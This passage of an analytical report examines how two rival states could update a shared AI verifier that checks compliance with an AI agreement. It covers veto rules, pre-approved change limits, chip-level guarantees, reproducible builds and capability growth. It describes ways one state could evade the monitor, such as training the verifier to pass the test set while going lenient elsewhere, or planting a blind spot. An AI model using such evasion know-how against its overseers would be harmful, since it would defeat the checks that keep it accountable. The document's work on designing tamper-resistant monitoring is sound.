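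One state can safely order a rollback alone because both states had already accepted the old version. Without the 90-day limit, B could use a rollback to bring back a gap it had been exploiting.

Emergencies need a faster procedure. If one state discovers that a specially worded record can make the verifier answer "compliant", it shouldn't have to wait three months for a repair. Either state could have the power to halt the verifier alone, but both would still have to sign any change to it. Records would be kept under seal during the halt and run through the verifier afterwards, so that neither state gained a period without checks. The states would sign an emergency patch after perhaps 72 hours of testing, and it would lapse after 30 days unless the board renewed it while the ordinary procedure was completed. Because a state could keep declaring emergencies to delay checks, the agreement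 would need to cap the number of days each could halt the verifier in a year.

The procedure is slow even when everyone cooperates. B's chip-count patch would spend 30 days in A's tests and 60 in the trial, and paperwork might bring the total to four months. During that time, the verifier would keep flagging B's harmless runs.

### What a veto is worth

The veto that protects each state from harmful updates also lets it block useful ones. Ford worried about the commission's powers but thought that earlier bodies of this type had suffered more from paralysis than from collusion. His example is a radar at Krasnoyarsk that the Soviet Union built in breach of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. American officials complained about it for years in the Standing Consultative Commission. Moscow denied the violation and insisted that the commission was the only proper place to discuss it. Having this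 forum helped Moscow delay, and the radar stood throughout the 1980s.

B is in a similar position over split workloads. The following invented scores show how much each outcome is worth to each state per year.

| Outcome | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| The retrained version goes into service | 6 | 5 |
| The old version stays in service | 3 | 7 |
| No verifier, and the agreement lapses | 1 | 2 |

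B prefers the agreement with the retrained verifier to no agreement, but it does best with the old verifier, which can't detect its split workloads. B's choice therefore depends on what happens if the board fails to agree.

If the two states deadlock, the old version continues. B gets 7 from the old version and 5 from the update, so it refuses to sign, either openly or by asking for more tests. A gains 3 from the update, so it could win B's signature with a concession worth between 2 and 3 on some other matter, but that would reward B for giving up a loophole. This default favours whichever state benefits from the verifier's current weaknesses, and the benefit grows as the verifier ages. Its merit is that nobody can use a deadlock to force through a bad version.

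If the baseline expires on a set date unless both states renew it, delay hurts both of them. B scores 2 if the agreement lapses and 5 under the new version, and A prefers even the old version to no agreement. A can insist on the new version and B on renewing the old one, and the result depends on which is readier to let the agreement lapse. With these scores A has a slight edge, since it would lose 2 by refusing B's terms while B would lose 3 by refusing A's. If B had already decided that it no longer needed the agreement, B would have the edge.

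New START suggests that a deadline does not reliably produce a deal. Both governments knew the final date for five years and let it pass. The telemetry exchange also needed a new decision each year. Without one, the two sides exchanged nothing, which suited whichever side wanted to reveal less.

**An interim version applies until the board decides.** If the retrained model goes into service at once, A gets its 6 and B has to bargain to have the model removed. But B can propose versions too, including one tuned to be lenient with B's records. This rule favours whoever proposes first, and it is only as safe as the conditions an interim version has to meet. START's commission had a similar rule. Under the U.S. State Department's *Additional Procedures Governing the Operation of the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission*, members could choose to observe a new agreement temporarily before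 it took full effect, but only if it did not alter rights or obligations. The same limit on the verifier would allow the faster patch but not the retrained model.

The United States and Russia disagreed on the same point when they ratified New START, each preferring the default that suited its own plans. Russia's ratification law called for the treaty's commission to settle how to count a new kind of strategic weapon before either side deployed it. The United States, which was considering such weapons, held that it could deploy them while the talks continued.

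The START procedures also had a remedy for delay. The treaty had five members after the Soviet Union broke up, and once at least two of them, including the United States, had signed an agreement, the others had 30 days to accept it or object. A member that did neither was treated as consenting, unless a signatory had exempted that agreement from the rule. A and B could adopt this rule for technical changes. It would keep a state from blocking a change by staying silent, but a state could still object before each deadline.

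For substantive changes, A and B might do better with a default that targets the specific gap in the verifier. Suppose A can produce a sample record of a violation that the current baseline passes, and B's engineers get the same result on their own copy. Every real record of that type would then go to human investigators until the board approves a fix, while the baseline stays in service for everything else. B's split workloads would no longer go unnoticed, so holding out might be worth 4 to B instead of 7, and B would do better to sign.

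This burdens an honest B, which would have to open its files to investigators over a weakness it had never used. A might also look for trivial gaps as a pretext for reading those files. Capping the number of record types under investigation at once would contain the problem, and both states would want to set the cap before either knew whose records it would protect.

Whichever default they choose has to take effect without a meeting. After 2021, Russia blocked the commission's work by not attending, so it did not need to veto anything. If A and B's default depended on the board declaring a deadlock, B could prevent the declaration in the same way, so the time limit should run from the date on the change request.

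## The case for authorising some changes in advance

Even if both states cooperated, a joint board would need about four months to install B's ten-line patch, and it could install nothing if one state stopped attending its meetings. A and B could avoid both problems by agreeing once on limits and pre-authorising any change within them.

The argument is strongest if AI advances faster than diplomats can meet to approve changes to the verifier. The New START commission was required to meet only twice a year, which was enough for adjusting the rules on missile covers. AI developers may release several new models between meetings, and the workload records may soon describe things that were not in the verifier's training data.

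Setting limits in advance also makes it harder for either state to delay updates for its own advantage. When A proposes a particular retrained model, B can estimate what it would lose and delay signing for that reason. When the two states negotiate limits, the updates do not exist yet, so it is harder to tell which state they will favour. After accepting the limits, B could no longer delay an update within them to protect a loophole.

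### Chips with updatable rules

The most detailed proposal for this kind of updating concerns AI chips. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would let a chip enforce rules about what it computes, or prove that it has followed them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes two parts. A guarantee processor, which outsiders can audit, monitors the AI chip and checks its work against the rules. A secure enclosure shows signs of tampering or, in a stronger version, permanently disables the chip when someone breaks in. For example, the guarantee processors in a data centre could add up the arithmetic used to train a model and halt the training at an agreed total. FlexHEGs were a design rather than a product, and Petrie and Aarne expected the automatic rule-checking to need significant research.

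The rules would be software, so somebody has to be able to change them. In his talk *flexHEG*, the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple (Davidad) set out three requirements for changing them.

He wants the rules to be updatable perhaps every ten minutes, so that governments could use them in an AI emergency. The guarantee processor would receive each new set of rules by broadcast, check the signatures and replace the old set. The broadcast could arrive through a data diode, a link that physically lets data in but not out, so an update could enter A and B's sealed facility without giving their records a way out. But two governments can't test a retrained model in ten minutes, so fast delivery helps only if they have already tested the update or agreed on limits that cover it.

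He also wants the parties who approve updates to be able to change the approval rule. The hardware would store a list of public keys and a number k, and install an update only if at least k of the listed parties had signed its hash. An update could replace the list or change k. States A and B might begin with two keys, both required, and later sign an update that admits state C and requires all three, without manufacturing new chips. If the new rule required only two of the three signatures, A and B could delete C's key in the next update.

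Finally, an update should be able to narrow permanently what later updates may do. One way is for the hardware to keep a set S of the rules it may still accept, and to let each update shrink the set but never enlarge it:

Sₜ₊₁ ⊆ Sₜ.

Suppose A and B allow the verifier's flag threshold to move between 0.45 and 0.55, and later narrow the range to 0.48–0.52. They could not then restore 0.55, even if both signed. A state that fears future pressure to weaken the verifier might value that commitment.

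Authorising changes in advance works for a number, which a chip can compare with a range. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, doubt that anyone could write a precise rule against future updates that disadvantage a particular state. A permanent provision may also contain a security hole, and Petrie and Aarne point out that nobody could then patch it without the users' cooperation.

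### Who signs

Aarne and Petrie's basic scheme requires every approver, probably a major state or bloc, to sign each update. An update would expire after a set time, such as three months, and the chips would then lock. If the approvers could not agree on a successor, a smaller group, such as a majority, could extend the current version, so that no single state could lock everyone's chips by refusing to sign.

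They also consider letting some number of members pass an update over the others' objections, but they expect major states to insist on a veto.

Both arrangements can be abused. A state that had found a way around the rules could refuse to sign the fix and become the only one not bound by them. If one signature were enough for an extension, a state could also agree to a stricter update but secretly keep running the old version in some of its data centres. The second abuse would be hard between A and B, because they share one machine and can both read its hash, but the first is the same problem as B's loophole.

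Petrie and Aarne's technical report suggests that replacing the whole system might need a supermajority of signatures, while moving a setting within an agreed range might need only a smaller majority. With only two states, a change within the range needs either both signatures, so each state keeps its veto, or one, so either state can install it alone. If one signature is enough, the agreed limits have to provide the protection that the other state's signature would have given.

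### Plans approved by a regulator

Regulators already let companies change AI products within limits agreed beforehand. In the United States, a company that significantly changes a medical device normally has to apply again to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In December 2022 Congress created an exception for changes that follow a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews together with the device. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a plan should have three parts:

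- a description of the specific changes the company intends to make, and how the device should perform afterwards;
- a protocol for making and testing them, covering data, retraining, performance tests and installation, with the pass marks fixed in advance;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the company will reduce the risks.

The current version of the FDA's guidance, from August 2025, keeps the three parts. The guidance is advisory, but if a manufacturer departs from an approved plan, the FDA would generally treat the device as adulterated and misbranded, and could seek its seizure or a court injunction.

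Companies have started to use the option. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 28 devices with such a plan, 15 of them in radiology, among the 168 authorised in 2024. These figures do not measure how many companies have since changed anything.

Fibresolve, which reads chest scans for signs of a scarring lung disease, is one device that has changed. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), a study with authors from the manufacturer, compared the approved version with its successor on the same 300 patients. The new version also uses age, sex and lung capacity, and the device falls back on the old one when those are missing. The plan required the new version to be no more than ten percentage points worse than the old one, both at detecting the disease and at clearing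 patients without it. It did slightly better on both, though the differences were too small to rule out chance. The two versions disagreed on ten patients, and the reported scores imply that the new version was right about eight of them and wrong about two.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has a similar but shorter rule. A company must have a high-risk AI system assessed again after a "substantial modification". Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that continues to learn is not a substantial modification if the company determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The Act sets no numerical limit on such changes. For most of the uses it lists as high-risk, the company carries out the assessment itself, which A and B could hardly copy.

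### A sample envelope

An envelope is the set of limits within which a change needs no new approval. The example below uses invented figures, and A and B would have to negotiate the real ones. It starts with what may change.

| Part of the verifier | Change allowed without the board |
|---|---|
| Program around the model | Repairs of faults that both states can reproduce |
| Outside libraries | Security releases, with storage between records switched off |
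| Flag threshold | Any value from 0.48 to 0.52 |
| Adapter | Retraining on agreed types of record, at a fixed size |
| Original weights, written instruction, hardware | None |
| Test sets, counting program, the envelope itself | None |

The remaining rules limit how far a permitted change may go:

1. Both states hold an open test set of 6,500 records. They agree that 3,000 show violations and 3,000 are harmless. The other 500 are of types whose status they dispute, such as split workloads.
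2. Each state also keeps 1,000 test records secret.
3. The new version may give a different verdict from the installed version on at most 60 of the 6,000 agreed records, or 1 per cent. It may differ from the original baseline on at most 180, or 3 per cent.
4. It may pass at most six violations that the original baseline caught, and it may not change any verdict on the disputed records.
5. The other state has ten days to run its secret records. It can block the update only by showing that more than ten verdicts change.
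6. Each state may propose two updates a year, and failed proposals count.
7. If an update meets the limits, one state's signature is enough to install it.
8. For 90 days afterwards, the facility automatically returns to the previous version if the share of real records flagged falls below half, or rises above double, the previous year's average.

B's chip-count patch would probably pass. If 40 of the harmless test records give the chip count on two lines, the patched verifier would clear all 40, which is under the limit of 60, and miss no extra violations. B could install it in about two weeks.

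Raising the threshold to 0.9 would immediately fail the test for advance authorisation. A's model that joins up split workloads would also fail, because it changes verdicts on disputed records, so it would go to the board. The list of disputed types is also useful because B would have to name any loophole it wanted to protect.

The allowance of six missed violations is a compromise, because a limit of zero might block nearly every adapter. Retraining tends to flip some borderline verdicts the wrong way even when it helps overall, as Fibresolve's two new mistakes suggest. A rule that false flags must drop equally for both states would block the chip-count patch if B were the only state that wrote the count on two lines.

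### Rivals are not regulators

A company wants its device on the market, and the FDA has authority over it because it needs permission to sell the next one and can have its devices seized if it breaks the plan. Nobody has that kind of authority over B, which might prefer a worse verifier to a better one. Mistakes are also easier to discover in medicine, because doctors often learn later how a patient fared, whereas a violation that the verifier passes may never be discovered.

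Authorising changes in advance would depend less on good faith if the facility itself enforced most of the limits. It can do this by running the installed version and the proposed one on the open test set and counting the answers that differ. Comparing two lists of 6,500 yes-or-no answers is simpler than comparing two radiation measurements, which Kütt and Glaser did with a program of about 4,000 bytes on a 1970s processor. A and B could freeze a counting program of that size, inspect it together line by line, and use it to enforce the limits on changes to a model that neither can read.

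B could still abuse the automatic reversal by filing a batch of odd records to push the flag rate outside its band and bring back a version it preferred. The board should therefore review each reversal, though by then B would have gained some time.

### Training to the test

The counting program can't show whether a new version behaves the same way on records outside the test set. Both Fibresolve versions were tested on the same 300 patients, and Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that this was not a new, independent validation. They did train the new version on different patients, but B might not keep its training and test data separate. It could train the adapter on the open test records, with the answers the baseline gave, and teach the model to be lenient on everything else. The count would then show almost no change, so the open set protects A against accidents but does little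 against sabotage.

A's secret records are harder for B to prepare for, as long as they stay secret. If A reported a score from 0 to 1,000 after each test, B could learn up to ten bits about the records each time. If A reported only pass or fail, and there were only two proposals a year, B would learn very little.

A could also block a good update by falsely reporting a failure. To prevent this, A would deposit a hash of each secret record before B proposed the update. A would add a random number to each record before hashing it, so that B could not guess the contents. To block the update, A would have to reveal the records whose verdicts changed. B could then check them against the deposited hashes and run both versions of the verifier on them. A would replace the revealed records with new ones.

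This leaves A free to choose difficult records. For example, A could fill its secret set with two-line chip counts and then veto B's patch without lying about the results. The states could require each secret set to contain an agreed mix of record types, but B could check only the records that A revealed. A secret set also would not reliably expose a planted blind spot.

### Many small steps

Limits on single updates do not limit their sum. Let d(V, W) be the share of test records on which versions V and W give different verdicts. If each update changes at most a share c, then after n updates

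d(V₀, Vₙ) ≤ d(V₀, V₁) + d(V₁, V₂) + … + d(Vₙ₋₁, Vₙ) ≤ nc.

If each of four yearly updates may change the verifier's results on 1 per cent of the test records, the verifier could differ from the certified version on 20 per cent of them after five years, even though every update was permitted. Under a looser limit that let each new version catch ten percentage points fewer violations than the last, four updates could lower a verifier's detection rate from 90 per cent to about 50 per cent. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* raises the same concern about medical software that keeps learning after its review.

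Measuring every version against the original baseline prevents this on the test records, and the sample envelope does so with its 3 per cent limit. The Fibresolve study also compared the new version with the one the FDA had first authorised. American law similarly requires a company seeking approval on the grounds that its device is equivalent to one with a change control plan to compare it with the version the FDA cleared before any changes under the plan. The modified version can become the standard for comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a new application. For A and B, the equivalent would be a board decision to adopt the current version as the new baseline.

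Test records may gradually stop resembling real ones, so the tests could miss drift as it builds up. A and B could run the original baseline beside the current version, as in the board's 60-day trial but permanently, and release the number of disagreements each quarter. A rise would give the board a reason to investigate, though it would not show which version was right.

A fixed reference point limits how far the verifier can change under the envelope when the board is not meeting. A verifier that keeps up with a changing industry has to move away from its baseline, and three updates that each used their full 1 per cent in the same direction would exhaust the total allowance. At four updates a year, that could happen within nine months. Until the board adopted a new baseline, every later change would have to stay within the 180 verdicts already used or undo some of them, which would in effect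 freeze the verifier.

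## The case for letting each side rebuild the verifier itself

Whether a board approves an update or an agreed envelope lets it through, A still has to judge a file that B's engineers made, and tests may miss anything the engineers hid in it. Instead of accepting that file, A could make its own copy from ingredients that B sends.

If B sends its ten-line patch as a finished program, that program might be many megabytes of machine instructions, and B could hide something anywhere in them. B can instead send the ten changed lines of source code, which A's engineers can read in an afternoon. They can then build the program on their own computers and compare hashes with B over the telephone. If the hashes match, A knows that the new program differs from the old one only in those ten lines, provided the build tools are sound.

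Letting each side rebuild the verifier also protects B. If a saboteur in B's laboratory altered the finished file, its hash would not match the one from A's rebuild. A's engineers would also need fewer visits to the sealed facility, because they could do most of their checking at home.

### How a reproducible build works

A build turns source code, which people can read, into a file that a computer can run. The talk *reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026) defines a build as reproducible if any party with the same source, build environment and instructions can recreate the specified files bit for bit. Free software projects adopted reproducible builds because anyone can read their source, but most users install a ready-made file and trust that it matches.

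For A and B, a rebuild would go like this:

1. They fix the source. Both write down the hash of the exact source code, including B's ten new lines.
2. They fix the tools. A list names every compiler and library by version and hash, and each state assembles the same set at home.
3. They remove accidental variation. Many programs record the time of the build or the folder in which it took place, so two honest builds differ. The states agree on a false date, a folder name, a time zone and an order for reading files.
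4. Each state builds the program alone, on its own computers.
5. They compare hashes. If these differ, a comparison tool unpacks both files and looks for the places where they diverge.
6. The facility installs the file only if its hash is the one that both states obtained.

Most of the work is in step 3. Levsen's slide on the common causes of mismatch lists timestamps six times, then build paths, then "all the rest", with a note that this might include backdoors. Engineers can also provoke errors during testing. For example, one tool shuffles the order in which a computer lists its files, so that a build that depends on that order fails.

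### How far Debian has got

Debian, a free operating system that volunteers assemble from tens of thousands of software packages, has made the largest relevant effort. For each package Debian distributes, a service uses the build record to recreate the tools that built it, then tries to produce the same file. According to Levsen's figures for May 2026, this succeeded for 97.2 per cent of the packages in the next release for ordinary PC processors, and for 98.3 per cent of those that run on any processor. The corresponding figures for the current release were 95.6 and 91.7 per cent. The project had fixed 4,347 bugs in the process.

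The rate was lower for the current release's security updates, at 82.7 per cent for PC processors. Only 15 source packages accounted for the mismatches, so the figure is based on few cases, but A and B would most want a match on urgent patches.

In May 2026 Debian's release team made reproducibility a requirement. Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* that the software that admits packages to the next release would now block new packages that nobody can reproduce and existing ones that are no longer reproducible. In a follow-up message, Gevers allowed for exceptions on request. Levsen calls the last step to 100 per cent reproducibility a political decision, not a technical one. This is encouraging for A and B, because their verifier would have far fewer parts than Debian.

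Rebuilds match the published files less often in Python, the language people use to write much AI software. In *No Snake Oil*, Dietrich, Sun and colleagues (2026) used two automatic tools to rebuild popular Python packages and compared the results with the published files. One tool matched 1,092 of 7,106 (15.4 per cent) and the other 1,131 of 5,908 (19.1 per cent). Many of the differences were harmless, such as a line naming the program that had packed the files. Using rules to ignore such differences, they could treat 60.2 per cent of the first tool's rebuilds from equivalent source as equivalent to the originals, and 78.9 per cent of the second's.

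A and B could adopt such rules, but they would have to agree on which differences are harmless, and a strict match avoids that argument. They could probably do better than these figures anyway, because they would control the original build and could record everything about it.

Software that was once reproducible can also stop being so. F-Droid, which distributes free Android apps, checks whether many of them are reproducible when it publishes them. Reproducible Builds (2026) summarises a study by Nanni, Malka and colleagues, who retested 18,904 app versions that had once passed. They could still build 83 per cent, and 94 per cent of those gave identical files, so about 78 per cent passed again. Missing outside software caused most of the failures. A and B would therefore have to store every tool and library alongside the baseline, or in a few years neither could rebuild the verifier they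 were using.

### Britain and Huawei

Debian's contributors want the builds to match, so a closer precedent for A and B is a centre in Banbury, England, where engineers vetted by Britain examined equipment from the Chinese company Huawei before and after it went into Britain's telephone networks. Huawei owned the centre, which opened in 2010. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre chaired the Banbury centre's oversight board, and a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair.

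The engineers wanted to match the source code Huawei showed them to the software in its equipment. According to the *HCSEC Oversight Board Annual Report 2020*, they first tried in 2011 and failed because the team at Huawei's headquarters had sent them only part of the source code. Huawei promised the full code and build tools in December 2016. The engineers had matched one product by 2018 and eight builds by the end of 2019, but the British authorities still described the matching as a "bespoke project" that Huawei might not sustain.

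It took nine years to get to eight builds, even with a supplier that wanted to keep its British customers. But much of the difficulty came from Huawei's habits. It maintained several versions of the same product, and the centre had to analyse five versions of one 5G base station for four network operators. A and B would have only one verifier, and they could make it reproducible from the first day.

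### What a match proves

A match proves that this source, built with these tools, produces this file, but not that the source is any good. The centre matched Huawei's builds and went on finding serious flaws in the code, and the *HCSEC Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* reported no overall improvement in software quality during 2020. The British authorities did not blame the flaws on the Chinese state. The flaws came mostly from bad engineering, and a faithful rebuild reproduces them.

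Matching hashes also do not prove that the tools are trustworthy. If A and B use the same corrupted compiler, they will both build the same corrupted file and their hashes will match.

A and B must also be sure that they rebuild from the same source they reviewed. In a paper that Reproducible Builds also summarises, Li, Jiang and colleagues compared the source code released for 2,984 Python packages with the public record of changes to each project. Pairing the two by version label, the usual method, failed for 15 per cent of packages. If A reviewed B's patch in one place and built from an archive that B had prepared in another, matching builds would not show that the verifier came from the code A had read. The remedy is to hash the source at the time of review.

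### The ingredients of a model

The same idea applies to an updated model if A and B treat its weights as the output of a build. Training takes far more ingredients than compiling a program. Harack and colleagues use the term "training plan" for the data, the algorithms, the settings and either the starting weights or a verifiable source of randomness for creating them. Anyone who holds the plan should be able to produce the model again, with small discrepancies from the hardware. For an exact match, A and B would have to fix all of the following:

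| Ingredient | What it affects | What both states need |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | The point from which training departs | The current baseline and its hash |
| Training examples and their labels | What the model learns | Every record, bit for bit |
| Data order | Which examples adjust the weights first | The full sequence, or the program that generates it |
| Training code and settings | The size and number of the adjustments | Source code and a complete list of settings |
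| Random seeds | Shuffling, and any random choices made during training | The seed numbers |
| Toolchain | How the arithmetic is carried out | The same versions, identified by hash |
| Hardware | How results are rounded and added up | The same chips, in the same number and layout |

Data order is on the list because each adjustment starts from where the last one ended. Imagine a model with a single weight w, which starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each example x:

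w ← w + 0.5(x − w).

Training on the same data in a different order can produce a different weight. If the examples are 0 and then 1, the weight ends at 0.5, but if they are 1 and then 0, it ends at 0.25.

A seed is the starting number for a program that generates random-looking numbers, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. A should care who picks it, because B could train a hundred versions with different seeds and propose the one whose mistakes suited B, and A would still rebuild that version perfectly. The states could prevent this by fixing everything else first and then throwing dice to choose the seed and the data order.

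Neither state can check the verifier's starting model by rebuilding it. If that was a public model, its developer may never have released the training data, and repeating the original training would cost about as much as the first run. A and B can realistically rebuild only what they have added since, such as an adapter trained on a few thousand records. Even then, rounding on different chips can change the weights slightly, which would prevent an exact match.

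### Examples that neither state wants to share

The training examples are the most awkward input to a rebuild. The best ones for teaching a verifier to recognise violations are real or suspected violations. Neither state will volunteer its own, so these examples will come mostly from what each has found out about the other.

Suppose an engineer in one of B's data centres has told A that a run filed as weather forecasting actually trained a large language model. A turns this into a training example for the verifier, with the number of chips, the hours and the label "flag". If A gives B the example so that B can repeat the verifier's training, B will recognise its own run and ask who knew about it. A's ordinary records are sensitive too, since they show what its companies are building and how much computing power they use.

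The other approaches don't force this choice to the same degree. A board can test a retrained model without seeing its training data, although it would be wiser to ask for the data. An exact rebuild needs every training example in full, because changing a single word may change the weights. State A could remove revealing details before training and give State B the edited data, but those details are often what distinguishes a violation from a harmless run.

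To make synthetic data jointly, the two states write a program that generates workload records, some compliant and some not, and share the program and its seed. Neither state discloses a real record, and both can rebuild everything, so this option requires the least trust.

Training on invented records lowers the verifier's quality instead. The verifier learns only the violations that both states can imagine and are willing to describe, and B has a strong reason to leave out its own methods. A could hide the weather-forecasting trick among twenty invented ones. B could not tell which one A had evidence for, but it would be alerted to all of them. Invented records may also miss the quirks of real ones. A can measure this at home by running the retrained verifier on its secret cases. If it catches 95 per cent of the invented violations but only 60 per cent of the real ones, A will know that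 the synthetic data are not good enough, but it can't show B why.

**A small cleared team** of engineers from both states sees the real examples, trains the model and reports only the hashes and test results. This gives the verifier the best available data, but the governments no longer rebuild anything themselves. Each relies on the word of its own team members.

The Banbury centre had about 40 staff, all with the clearance that Britain requires of its intelligence officers. Getting that clearance typically took six months. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2019) reported that the clearance rules had again ruled out many candidates, and that one person failed vetting after starting work and had to leave. British security teams approved the building, and Huawei approved it as a place to keep all of its source code. A and B might be able to agree on a building in a similar way.

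Staffing is harder. One government vetted everybody at Banbury, whereas A would have to let B's nationals read evidence from A's informants, and could not make them forget it. Loyalties were divided even at Banbury. The centre normally reported flaws to the British authorities, the operators and Huawei at the same time, but it could delay giving Huawei the details of a nationally significant flaw, and it did so in 2019. In a joint team, A's and B's engineers would both be under pressure to delay telling the other side about flaws.

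A gives B a hash of each training example, with a random number mixed in as for the secret test records, and promises to disclose the examples after perhaps five years. Meanwhile, the states train the model in a data centre that both have inspected. Harack and colleagues suggest that such a data centre could host every phase of training. The data centre's hardware certifies that the weights came from examples with those hashes. Once A discloses the examples, B can check them against the hashes and repeat the training run.

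The verifier again learns from real cases, and A cannot swap the examples afterwards. But for five years B has to rely on a model trained on examples it has not seen. B might ask to open a random 5 per cent of them immediately. If A had planted 40 bad examples among 4,000, that sample would miss them all about 13 per cent of the time. With ten bad examples, it would miss them all about 60 per cent of the time. A larger sample would miss them less often, but it would also expose more of what A wants to keep secret.

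The promised disclosure may also not happen. The informant might still be in danger after five years, or the agreement might have lapsed by then, ending the duty to disclose. If A refuses to open the files, B could demand a return to the last version whose data both states have seen. But each update starts from the previous version's weights, so the verifier would also lose every update made after the disputed one, and by then there may be several.

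Even if A never disclosed any examples, B could still run its own past records through the copies of the old and new versions it keeps at home. If only the verdict on the weather-forecasting run changed, B would learn roughly what the informant told A. A could hold the example back until the informant was safe, or bundle it with many unrelated changes, but in the meantime the verifier would keep passing a violation that A knew about.

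## How much a frozen verifier loses as the systems it monitors improve

If A withholds one training example to protect an informant, the verifier keeps missing one trick, but a freeze keeps out everything learned since certification. The loss from a freeze depends on which jobs A and B give the verifier and on how fast the AI systems behind the records improve.

### Which jobs age

Comparing two SHA-256 hashes and checking total declared chip-hours against a limit are mechanical checks that will work the same way in ten years. But judging whether a run declared as weather forecasting really is one requires knowing how people currently build forecasting models, and a frozen verifier has learned nothing since its training ended.

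Baker and colleagues break the checking of an AI agreement into four questions. Did the declared runs produce the declared models and outputs? Do those models have the properties that the rules require? Does the declared work account for everything the known data centres did? Is anyone running hidden data centres or scattered collections of chips? Fairly simple programs can do much of the checking for the first and third questions, by repeating a sample of the declared work on trusted machines and testing whether the declared work explains the power a data centre drew. For the second, someone has to judge which tests would reveal a dangerous ability. The fourth falls mostly to inspectors and intelligence agencies.

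| Job | What it takes | When it ages |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing hashes | A fixed formula | Hardly ever |
| Counting chips | Inspectors, or signals from the chips | When new types of chip start to matter |
| Adding up chip-hours | Arithmetic | The sum stays right, but the limit may stop meaning much |
| Repeating a sample of declared work | Trusted machines that can run it | When the work needs newer hardware |
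| Classifying runs by power draw and network traffic | Samples of what ordinary work looks like | When training methods change |
| Judging what a research run is for | Current knowledge of the field | With each new line of research |
| Judging whether a model's answers hide something | Ability not too far below the model's | With each stronger model |

Even a frozen verifier that only classifies computing runs by their outward signs will lose accuracy, because algorithms keep getting more efficient and developers are learning to spread training over many sites. The *Summary* of verification research by MIRI, an American group that regards powerful AI as a threat to human survival, explains that large training runs stand out because their chips have to exchange huge amounts of data. Inspectors who had sampled a data centre's ordinary work could learn which patterns are innocent, but MIRI warns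 that such indirect methods are hard to defend against a determined cheat.

Rules also become outdated. Suppose the agreement caps every run at a fixed number of operations, and each year better algorithms halve the operations needed to reach a given ability. After two years, a run just under the cap could produce a model that would have needed four times as many operations at the start. The program that counts operations would still be accurate, so retraining it would not fix the problem. Only the two governments could do that, by lowering the cap.

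A and B could therefore build the verifier in two pieces. They could freeze the first, a small program that handles hashes and sums, for a decade or more, and the second, the model that makes the judgements, for a much shorter term.

### How fast the monitored systems improve

The best-known measure of the pace of AI improvement comes from METR, an American non-profit that tests AI systems. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, called its 50 per cent time horizon. In January METR (2026) estimated that this horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, or about 4.3 months. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, an independent refit of the data, also found a doubling time of about 4.3 months, with a plausible range from 3.7 to 5.1.

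The doubling time seems to be more robust than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in late November, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But if all the human times were off by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3.

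METR has since added more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, in its update of 20 November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially.

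A second measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines many benchmark results into one score. The research institute Epoch AI gave GPT-5 a score of 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra 167 in September 2026. Scores shift by about a point between editions, and Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 166. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first models trained to reason at length appeared. In METR's sample, a rise of about five points on the index corresponded to one doubling of the time horizon at 80 per cent success, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Fourteen points a year would then be 2.8 doublings, or one every 4.3 months. The agreement with the first measure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the five-point rule comes from METR's own data.

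Progress inside Anthropic shows signs of speeding up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks at the company and concluded that scores on its own version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't check this well because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Naam adds that much of the publicly visible gain came from Anthropic catching up with its competitors.

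The investigation covered three unreleased Anthropic models trained between July and October. Public indexes mostly describe released models, but the verifier has to handle whatever B's laboratories use internally.

### The cost of a delay

If task length doubles every d months, then over a freeze of t months it grows by a factor of

2^(t/d).

The table uses a doubling time of four months, with the 3.7 to 5.1 range of the independent refit in the last column.

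| Length of freeze | Doublings | Growth in task length | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 | 2 times | 1.7 to 2.1 |
| 12 months | 3 | 8 times | 5 to 9 |
| 18 months | 4.5 | about 23 times | 12 to 29 |
| 36 months | 9 | 512 times | about 130 to 850 |

The last row is a long extrapolation that would turn a 12-hour horizon into one of about 6,000 hours, or three years of full-time work. If the doubling time fell by the factor METR found at Anthropic, to about two months, the horizon would double more than five times during a freeze of only 12 months, growing about 50-fold.

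The joint board would also need roughly four months for B's ten-line patch, which is longer than GPT-6 Astra went without a successor. OpenAI began to release that model in September, and its successor was out by 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

The verifier also begins to fall behind before it enters service. Both states must be able to inspect the model they start from, so they will probably choose an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. Such models trail the best closed ones, which only their owners can examine. In May 2026, Epoch estimated the lag at about four months. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that the best open-weight model scored about the same on cybersecurity as the top closed models of six or seven months earlier. The October figure is newer but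 covers only one subject.

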